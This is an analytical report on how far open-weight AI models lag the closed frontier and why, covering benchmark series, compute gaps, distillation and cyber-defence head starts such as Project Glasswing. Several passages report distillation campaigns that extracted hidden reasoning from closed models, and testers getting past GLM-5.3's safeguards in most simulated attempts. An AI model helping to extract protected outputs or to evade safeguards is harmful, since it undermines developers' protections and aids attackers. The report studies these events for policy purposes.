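The size of the drop in July 2024 is partly due to chance. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 125.71 that June, a quarter of a point below GPT-4. If it had scored slightly above GPT-4, its lag would have been measured from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro of February 2024 and would have been 3.7 months instead of 14.8.

Epoch AI's published estimate of the lag fell from about a year in November 2024 to three months in October 2025, but the two figures used different measures. On the May 2026 scores, which apply the same measure to both dates, the lag grew by two months. The best open-weight model in early November 2024 was Qwen2.5-72B, and a closed model had reached its level four and a half months earlier. The best at the end of October 2025 was Qwen3 Thinking, which was six and a half months behind.

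The three-month figure is an average for the whole period since January 2023. It is low despite the long wait for a match to GPT-4, probably because Epoch AI averaged over capability levels, and only over levels where it could compare the two records. GPT-4 is the earliest closed model with a score in the May data, at 126. Open-weight models spent all of 2023 below that level, so most of what they achieved that year probably doesn't enter the average. The wait to match GPT-4 then counts for only a point or so of the scale.

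### How little the data say about 2023

Llama 2-70B, Meta's main open-weight release of 2023, scores 113 on the ECI. It came out in July, four months after GPT-4, but four months clearly understates the lag. The GPT-3.5 model behind the first version of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, has no score in the data but may have been better than Llama 2. If so, the lag was at least seven and a half months. It could easily have been more than a year, but confirming that would require scores for older closed models.

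The score gap is easier to track through 2023 than the lag in months, because calculating it doesn't require dates for earlier models. When GPT-4 came out, the best open-weight model, Meta's LLaMA-65B, scored 17 points lower. By December 2023, Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, had cut the gap to 8 points. This narrowing came before most of the claims that open models were catching up.

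The average gap that Epoch AI found for early 2026 was also eight points. In December 2023, that gap meant a lag of at least nine months, since GPT-4 was nine months old and still far ahead of Mixtral. In 2026, it meant a lag of four months if near-ties count as catching up, or six if they don't. The gap in ability was about the same, but the lag was shorter because the frontier was moving much faster.

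The frontier barely moved at first after GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, scored only 4 points higher, a gain of about 0.27 points a month. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that OpenAI designed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter. Open-weight models caught up during this slow period, gaining 11 points between December 2023 and July 2024. By the winter of 2025–26 the frontier was advancing over four times as fast.

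After that, the gap on the ECI swung widely. It was about 1 point in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B came out, and almost 12 in mid-December, when OpenAI released the full version of o1. Around that time, Epoch AI found o1 ahead of the best downloadable model, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on the science test GPQA Diamond and by 29 on a set of hard mathematics problems. Five weeks after o1, DeepSeek-R1 cut the ECI gap to 3 points. A comparison of only two dates from this period can therefore show the gap either narrowing or widening, depending on the dates chosen.

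### A straight line to 3 December 2026

The best-known evidence for a steady narrowing uses the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. yaroslavvb applied the version current in June 2026 to models of all dates. Of the 324 open-weight models, 23 scored higher than every earlier one. The lag of these 23 at release peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and had shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026.

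Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) half-jokingly predicts that the lag will fall to zero. On a similar chart, the lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since around summer 2024, and Dborin fitted a line to it.

He then repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks for which Artificial Analysis publishes results. For each month, he calculated the lag on every benchmark, averaged the lags and fitted a line to the averages. The line was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. His earlier analysis had suggested that the trailing models were about to catch up, even though it used the same firm's tests of the same models.

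Most of the difference came from coding. On the firm's coding index, open-weight models went from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks the lag grew moderately. If coding was one of the 18 benchmarks, that fall alone would have lowered the average lag by about three quarters of a month, so the other 17 lags must have grown by about 0.8 months on average to keep it flat. An index that gives coding more than one eighteenth of the weight, as the Intelligence Index probably does, would show the lag narrowing.

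The date when such a line reaches zero also depends heavily on which model comes last. In yaroslavvb's series, a line from DeepSeek-V3 to GLM-5.2, which was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, reaches zero in late March 2027. A line from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was 2.2 months behind in April, reaches zero in September 2026. The predicted dates differ by more than six months, even though GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out less than two months apart.

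The prediction looked almost right for a few days in October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index, before Artificial Analysis changed the tests. On 3 December itself, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the firm's Progress Index. Dborin's other line, at just under five months, was not very accurate either, but it covered individual benchmarks, and nobody has updated it to December.

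### Benchmarks that belong to an era

Cloutier and colleagues object to any single trend line because everyone moves on to a harder benchmark once the best models have saturated the current one.

RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, tracks model scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models had effectively solved it within 16 months of GPT-3.5's score in December 2022, and by late 2024 a DeepSeek model matched Claude Sonnet at about 96%. Even a small open-weight model from May 2026, with 8 billion parameters, scores 93%, whereas a Llama model of similar size scored 15% in July 2023. Anyone still using GSM8K to measure the lag would conclude that it disappeared two years ago.

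New benchmarks have the reverse problem of being too hard to rank older models. Llama 2-70B scored 25% on GPQA Diamond, the same as guessing on four-option questions, so the test can't show how far Llama 2 trailed in 2023. The Intelligence Index has the same weakness because it is made of current, difficult tests. yaroslavvb warns that its order of 2023 models is noisy, and had to remove the small model Solar Mini because the index ranked it above open-weight models that were plainly stronger. This noise may also affect the 9.8-month peak. DeepSeek-V3 was no better on the Intelligence Index than Claude 3 Opus, released in early March 2024, but on the ECI it was 6 points better and only 3.4 months behind the frontier.

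Cloutier and colleagues therefore divide the history of language models into three eras, called early scaling, reasoning and agentic. For each era they chose tests that people cared about at the time, set the best score on each to 100 and averaged the results. In their account, a leading developer starts each era with a breakthrough and jumps ahead, and then others work out what it did and close the gap. They measured how long open-weight models took to reach the closed model that started the era:

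- In the early scaling era, Llama 2-70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open-weight models did not close this gap until Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 86 in July 2024.
- In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, DeepSeek-R1 came within 12.1 points, and its May 2025 update closed the gap after 8.5 months.
- In the agentic era, which began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Kimi K2.6 took the lead after 4.8 months.

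Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era. That conclusion rests on three intervals, and at least two of them depend on debatable choices. They start one era with Opus 4.5 because experts found it more reliable in use, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own agentic tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. The interval for the reasoning era is more doubtful. The original DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days, or 4.3 months, after o1-preview and scored 4 points above it on the ECI. With that figure, the time to catch up rose from 4.3 months to 4.8.

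They acknowledge that they chose their tests partly by taste. They also admit that Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on their agentic tests, but they still prefer Fable for their own work. If these tests overstate the ability of open-weight models more than the older tests did, the latest interval is too short.

The narrowing probably isn't due to the long tests that closed developers now run before release, which could make followers look quicker than they are. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, while Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic finished training Mythos at most 114 days before Fable 5 came out. If these two cases are typical, counting from the end of training would lengthen the early lag more than the recent one, and the narrowing would be larger.

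The ECI and the Progress Index can still support long comparisons, because they don't need one test to cover the whole period. But if trailing models are better at school mathematics than at long programming tasks, or the reverse, switching from one kind of test to the other can look like a change in the lag.

### A steady six months

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), Nathan Lambert put the gap at about six months and "holding steady". He thought it by far the most likely that the best open models would stay six to nine months behind. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. Lambert builds open models and is one of their best-known advocates, so he has little reason to play down their progress.

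He observes that every four to six months a new open-weight model prompts discussion of how open models are closer than ever. The lag's sawtooth pattern may explain why, since the lag shrinks at these releases and few people write about it while it grows again. Someone who followed only the launches of DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would have read three times that the lag was narrowing.

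Lambert did expect open models to stay close behind in one field, coding, because public training code is plentiful and a program can check the answers. His expectation agrees with Dborin's finding, but it may apply less to private tests such as CAISI's PortBench, on which GLM-5.2 did no better than the older DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### The series side by side

The table includes estimates from earlier sections. The 17-benchmark study is the one that compared public and private tests.

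| Series | Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index, at release | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 2 to 3.5 months (mid-2026) | Narrowing |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Time to match the first model of an era | 8.5 months (to May 2025) | 4.8 months (to April 2026) | Narrowing |
| UK AISI | Hacking tests | 6 to 10 months (models of January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) | Narrowing |
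| Raschka | Progress Index, at release | 71 days (July 2024), 130 days (January 2025) | 95 days (July 2026), 64 days (November 2026) | No steady trend |
| Dborin | Average over 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months | Just under 5 months (mid-2026) | Flat |
| Lambert | Judgement | About 6 months | About 6 months (February 2026) | Flat |
| Epoch AI | ECI, near-ties allowed | 3 months (average from January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (average from January to May 2026) | Slightly wider |
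| 17-benchmark study | Time each score threshold stood | Shortest around January 2025 | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones (May 2026) | Widening |
| CAISI | American and Chinese trend lines | – | 8 months (spring 2026) | Widening |

Raschka's list also includes Amazon's Ergo, at 175 days, but Ergo doesn't belong in a trend of the best open-weight models because it wasn't the best when it came out.

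Different starting points explain much of the disagreement. yaroslavvb's lag shrinks from a peak at DeepSeek-V3, while the 17-benchmark study's lag grows from a low at DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek released the two models only 25 days apart, but R1 was a large improvement in reasoning, so a lag tracked from just before its release tends to fall and one tracked from just after tends to rise.

The choice of tests explains much of the rest. The lag has narrowed most clearly on an index with many coding and agent tests, and on tests of hacking. On broader sets of benchmarks, the lag stayed flat or grew up to spring 2026. In the 17-benchmark study, the lag has grown since R1 on both public and private tests, so contamination of the public tests can't be the only cause. But some of the study's older scores come from the developers, which makes its early figures less reliable.

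Missing scores can make the lag appear to have grown recently. In October 2025 Epoch AI warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because several new open-weight models had no score yet. The best open-weight model with a score was DeepSeek's updated R1 from May, which was more than ten months behind the frontier by the end of October. Once Epoch AI had scored Qwen3 Thinking, the measured lag for the same date fell to six and a half months. The missing score for DeepSeek V4 Pro may have had a similar effect in spring 2026.

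### Findings that hold on every measure

Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and none of these series puts the best open-weight model more than ten months behind in 2026. To that extent, the common account that the lag has narrowed is right. The ECI and the 17-benchmark study both show a short lag around the release of R1, so most of the improvement came before 2025. Whether the lag has continued to narrow since then depends on the measure.

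Most of the series stop in spring or summer 2026, before GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The later evidence leans towards narrowing. Mozilla found a gap of five ECI points on 1 September, compared with Epoch AI's average of eight for early 2026. Five points equal a little over four months of progress at the frontier's pace in the winter of 2025–26 (about 1.15 points a month), or a little over two at its pace from April to November 2026 (about 2.2). CAISI's overall estimate fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The shortest lag Raschka reports is 64 days, for K3.1 Pro.

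But 64 days is only a week less than the 71 days he gives for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and the lag grew after that. If no better open-weight model appears, K3.1 Pro's lag will reach six months on 1 March 2027.

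## Why followers stay months behind

The leading developers have far more computing power than their followers, which on its own could keep them more than two years ahead. Followers trail by less than that because reproducing a result takes less computing power than finding it first.

### The gap in computing power

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, according to Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026). OpenAI spent even more.

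Computing power is also unevenly divided between countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Lambert cited an estimate to PodRocket that OpenAI alone had about 11% in spring 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total, and that Huawei's large data centre in Horinger has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest.

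A follower with less computing power can still reach the leader's level later, because better methods and data keep reducing the computation that a given level requires. Suppose this requirement falls threefold a year, and a follower can use only a quarter of the computation that the leader used. After t years the requirement has fallen by a factor of 3^t, so the follower gets there when 3^t = 4:

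t = ln 4 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.26 years, or about 15 months

A follower with a tenth of the leader's computation would lag 25 months behind. The lags measured in 2026 were much shorter, from about two to ten months.

Followers stay only months behind partly because they also get more computing power each year. New AI computing capacity worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year. If a follower's training computation grows at that rate, it closes the gap by a factor of 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 a year. A fourfold gap then takes about 8 months to close, and a tenfold gap about 14.

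Release delays and public tests also make the measured lag look shorter than it is. But even a real lag of eight months is shorter than a tenfold gap in computing power would suggest. On these assumptions, followers would have to use their computing power about 2.6 times as efficiently as the leaders to be only eight months behind, and about five times as efficiently to be only four months behind.

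Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 did even better, using a tenth of the training computation of OpenAI's o1. If the computation needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, a tenfold saving should take 25 months, but R1 matched the preview version of o1 in just over four. The estimate for o1 is speculative, though. Reasoning models were also new, so there were probably large savings still to find.

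### How followers make up the difference

Ho looks for ways a developer with little computing power could compete with one that has ten times more. A trick that helps both equally is no use, because the gap stays tenfold.

**Followers' own inventions.** A shortage of chips pushes developers to use less computing power and to try risky ideas that companies would avoid in a huge training run. DeepSeek, for example, invented a more efficient way for models to keep track of long texts. But testing ideas also takes computing power, and some inventions save more at larger scale. Most of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Ho therefore thinks leaders probably improve their methods faster than followers do.

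Followers can copy leaders' methods by reading papers, picking up gossip and working out what a leader must have done. Knowing that something is possible also helps. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months, although it knew only the outline of the design. Ho has heard that Anthropic rebuilt OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after o1's announcement. Leaders can copy followers too, especially when followers publish their weights. Ho points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't eliminated their research costs.

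Followers can gain knowledge by hiring researchers from the leaders, but researchers also move the other way, and the leaders pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho does not think copying and hiring together come close to making up for a tenfold gap.

**Distillation**, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers much more than leaders, who have no stronger model to learn from. Ho's best guess is that it shrinks the gap severalfold, but not tenfold. That is about the size of the 2.6- to 5-fold efficiency gain needed above, but the match is only suggestive because the threefold fall is an assumption and Ho calls the evidence patchy.

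DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's outputs. One with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with 72% for R1, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 34%. On a set of mathematics problems, however, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 84%, compared with 97% for R1, so a narrow skill is much easier to transfer than broad knowledge.

Copying also puts a rough lower limit on the lag. In Ho's example, even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. Lags can be shorter because followers also make progress in parallel and can improve an existing base model instead of training a new one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI built by improving an existing base model, was 64 days behind at release. If copying is the main explanation, the lag should be longest after advances that require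 a new base model, and it should never quite disappear.

### What is documented about distillation

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that by April, Google and OpenAI had reported similar campaigns.

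Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between late April and early June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts since early July to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. OpenAI linked part of that campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

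These accusations come from competitors, and outsiders can't check the counts. They are specific enough that some large-scale distillation very probably took place, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of its effect. Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Yet Moonshot AI and Z.ai, not MiniMax or Alibaba, held the open-weight record for most of early 2026.

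American developers also borrow from China, building products on Chinese open-weight models, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

### Why nobody knows how many months it saves

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has pointed out that there is no good estimate of how much distillation shortens the lag. A proper estimate would require training the same model twice, once with the leader's outputs and once without. Followers could do this, but they have little reason to publish the result.

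Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified and the second 71.8%, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. This shows that full reasoning is worth protecting, but it doesn't show how a student would have done without any Claude data. Results from one coding test also can't be converted into months of general progress.

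Benchmark scores don't separate a follower's own research from what it copied either. Some of the copying is also second-hand. CNAS (2026), another American think tank, notes that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities, others can distil from that developer's model.

Ho's "several times" covers a wide range. Under the worked example's assumptions, with followers' computing power growing, a twofold efficiency gain shortens the lag by four months and a fivefold gain shortens it by almost ten.

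Opinions differ on how much distillation helps followers keep up. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that Chinese developers have stayed close through large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls. It has a commercial interest in stopping both. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new model's reasoning a good start, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Lambert thinks distillation probably explains much of how open models keep up, but matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error.

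The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did well on general tests but badly at hacking. This could mean that Moonshot AI trained K3 on the outputs of Claude, which Anthropic's safeguards block from answering advanced hacking requests, or simply that Moonshot AI didn't train K3 for hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became good at hacking a month later despite the same safeguards. Anthropic says Z.ai distilled this ability from American models. If so, the safeguards did not prevent it.

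### Why distillation ties followers to the leaders

A follower can't distil a model until it can access the model's outputs. SCSP repeats a report that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. If followers get most of their progress from distillation, they speed up and slow down with the leaders, and the lag in months stays about the same. If they depend mainly on their own research and chips, they would catch up whenever the frontier slowed, including when leaders slowed down on purpose.

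tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore separate China's homegrown capabilities from those derived from the United States, which include smuggled chips as well as distillation. The newsletter article *America First* suggests measuring what share of each new foreign model depends on public American ones, but nobody has done so yet.

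Distillation is much better for catching up with the frontier than for overtaking it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* goes too far in claiming that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher, since a developer can distill from several teachers and then improve the student with reinforcement learning.

Open-weight models caught up in 2024, after a period of little progress at the frontier, but they did not go on to take a clear lead. This could have happened if followers were working independently or if they ran out of stronger models to copy, so it is unclear from this history which explanation is right.

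### What could lengthen the lag

**Chip shortages.** Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. It estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Ho thinks the gap in computing power has been fairly stable so far, which has kept the lag stable too, but he sees reasons for it to grow.

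If the shortage is taking effect, the gap in training compute between the best American and Chinese models should widen, and new Chinese base models should become rarer. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both reused existing base models, but those were only two or three months old, so the reuse isn't yet a sign of the shortage.

**Restricted access to outputs.** Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's testers extracted hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. Distillers can still train on final answers and summaries, or turn to a less protected model.

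If these defences work, models trained from late 2026 onwards should fall further behind. Interconnected predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large ones such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data. If independent companies fell further behind than large ones, that would be better evidence that the defences work than a longer lag for everyone, which a chip shortage could also cause. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 11 days after Anthropic's announcement, which is too soon for it to be a good test.

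**AI may be speeding up the leaders' research.** If the best models make their developers' research faster, the leaders could pull away even if the gap in computing power stayed constant. 祁 (2026) suspects in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that this has begun, noting that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 47. But much of that gap appeared when Artificial Analysis changed the index's tests in October. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Denain, of Epoch AI, told Lambert that the figures OpenAI and Anthropic had published by September were not strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. Fable 5.2 has since scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index, but it is only one model.

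Evidence of such an effect would require the lag in months, not just the score gap, to grow on a fixed set of tests while the ratio of computing power stayed the same.

Alibaba already keeps its best models closed while publishing most of the others. If more open developers did the same, the open-weight lag would grow but the Chinese lag would not. An early sign would be a longer wait between a model's launch as a service and the release of its weights. In 2026, Moonshot AI and Z.ai released weights within about two weeks of launch.

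**China's export controls.** In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and simplifies licences for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). These controls would probably have little effect on the lag as drafted. Officials had earlier discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report cited in Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. The clearest sign of a real restriction would be a final list without the exemption, or a leading Chinese model whose developer could publish the weights only inside China.

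### What could shorten the lag

**More chips for followers.** The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would supply computing power that Chinese chipmakers could not match with their own output before 2028 or 2029. Trade figures would show such exports, and larger Chinese training runs should follow within months.

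Better Chinese chips would have the same effect. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. A near-frontier model would be stronger evidence if outsiders could confirm that it was trained entirely on Chinese hardware.

American open-weight developers such as Amazon don't face export controls. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) puts Amazon's Ergo six months behind the frontier, compared with eight to nine months for earlier American open-weight models. The overall open-weight lag will shrink only if one of these developers overtakes the best Chinese models.

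Money alone may not be enough to catch up. Lambert also quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who says the most talented researchers mostly work at a few leading American companies. Patel thinks Moonshot AI is probably just as skilled as those companies but badly short of computing power.

Ho thinks a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power is unlikely to find a method efficient enough to make up the difference, but doesn't rule it out. Lambert thinks such a discovery is most likely to come from China, because its developers build openly on each other's work. Evidence of a breakthrough would be a follower reaching a new ability first and the American leaders taking months to reproduce it. Even then, the follower's advantage might be brief, since the leaders could apply a published method with ten times the computing power.

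## The lag as time for defence or for a pause

UK AISI treats the lag in hacking as preparation time for defenders. In its general form, the argument is that a lag of L months gives society L months to prepare for each new danger. This holds only if four things are true:

- A dangerous capability appears first in a model whose developer restricts access to it.
- Defenders find out about it when it appears.
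- Models with the same capability and weak safeguards follow L months later.
- Defenders can do enough useful work in the meantime.

The best test so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model so they can find and fix flaws in important software. Their head start over attackers ended no later than 28 August, 143 days later, when Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3.

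### Whether a restricted model comes first

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale 16 days later. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. But this could be because the capability was less dangerous than Anthropic feared or because OpenAI's safeguards worked.

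Some of the capability was also commercially available before April. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes how Niels Provos replicated some of Mythos Preview's findings with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, using a harness (a program that directs a model through a task). Attackers may therefore have had much of what they needed to find flaws before the head start began. The case for a real head start is stronger when it comes to building complete attacks, which Anthropic says no earlier model could do without human help.

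### When defenders find out

Defenders can't start preparing until they know about a capability, so those outside Anthropic couldn't use the 42 days when only its staff had Mythos Preview.

Testers can also miss a capability, as Japan's AI Safety Institute at first did with GLM-5.3. If they missed one in a leading closed model, defenders could lose weeks of warning.

### How long followers take, and what theft would do

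An average lag is a poor predictor of when other models will match a particular capability. According to SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Anthropic expected many other companies to build models of Mythos's class within six to 12 months. That forecast may prove right, but defenders have to be ready for the first such model that attackers can use freely. Anyone who had planned for six months would have been about 40 days late for GLM-5.3.

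The first follower is usually faster than the average one. Suppose five developers each take between four and 12 months to match a capability, with every time in that range equally likely. The average wait is eight months, but the first of the five arrives after 5.3 months on average.

Followers can also catch up faster on a dangerous skill by training for it specifically. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding security flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

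Defenders can run out of time on one target while they still have time on another. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 broke into every Firefox version they tried but failed against Chrome, although they spent about $100,000 on each browser. They warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed against Chrome.

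Theft of a model's weights would end the lag immediately, at least for the thief, and possibly without anyone noticing. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out that Mythos Preview had made Anthropic's weights much more valuable to steal. The more valuable a withheld capability is, the more the lag depends on the developer's own security.

Followers can lengthen the lag a little by delaying the release of their weights. Z.ai gave selected partners access to GLM-5.3 during the two weeks before it released the weights. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also added safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

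### What Project Glasswing fixed before GLM-5.3

Glasswing's partners search their own software with Mythos Preview. Anthropic also searches open-source programs and reports what it finds to their maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after the code. Outsiders can count only the open-source results.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted them for the security company VulnCheck 11 days after GLM-5.3's weights came out. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) updated the count in November. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the November figures with Anthropic's dashboard, which includes patches from maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report. The table also uses Aspen Digital's figure for patches in May and the number of open reports in November from *Anthropic's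 Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

| Open-source results | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | – | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's broader count | 75 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

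Around the time GLM-5.3 first became available for anyone to download, maintainers had patched 421 flaws by the broader count, or 1.6% of the possible flaws found. Most of those possible flaws had never reached a maintainer. Of the about 2,500 that had, maintainers had patched roughly one in six.

People's time was the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. Maintainers were also short of time, and several asked Anthropic to slow down its reports, according to Aspen Digital.

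VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, made the results look worse than they were by using the ledger, which showed only 15 new fixes between September and November. The broader count showed 208, so maintainers were still patching about 100 flaws a month, as they had from May to September. At that rate, they would need about three and a half years to clear the reports open in November.

Many of those reports don't need a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, analysed 34 of them and found that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor flaws. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The number of serious flaws still open in August is unknown, but it was therefore far smaller than the total suggests.

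Partners with their own security teams seem to have done much better. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual five to ten a month. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations was 142% higher in April than in a typical month of 2025, and 262% higher in May. Spending alone may explain some of that increase, since Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for the work.

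AI does not yet speed up the repair of software flaws as much as their discovery. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious flaws under varying conditions. The models rarely closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved.

Repairs can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was and users remain exposed until they install it. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview could turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack in hours instead of weeks. By October, GLM-5.3 could do the same for Firefox in under two days, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, which Ament and colleagues think may be too slow. Patches that users installed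 before August were safer than patches published later, because few attackers had a model that could exploit them in time.

### Why so little went wrong

Nathan Lambert argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. GLM-5.3 had roughly the same abilities, its weights had been out for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. Then came a wave of critical security flaws that some people called "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but he was nervous about it. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox attack, for example, a criminal still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

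The lack of visible harm doesn't show whether the head start mattered, because we would expect little harm either if defenders had fixed the worst flaws in time or if the danger had been small all along. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which fits either explanation. A better test would compare attacks on software that Glasswing had searched before August with attacks on similar software that it hadn't.

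### When progress speeds up

A steady lag can still mean less safety, because defenders have to deal with a larger change in the same number of months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a four-month lag covered 4.6 points at the frontier's pace in the winter of 2025–26 (1.15 points a month) and 8.8 points at its pace from April to November 2026 (2.2 points a month). Human review, software releases and staff training haven't doubled in speed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

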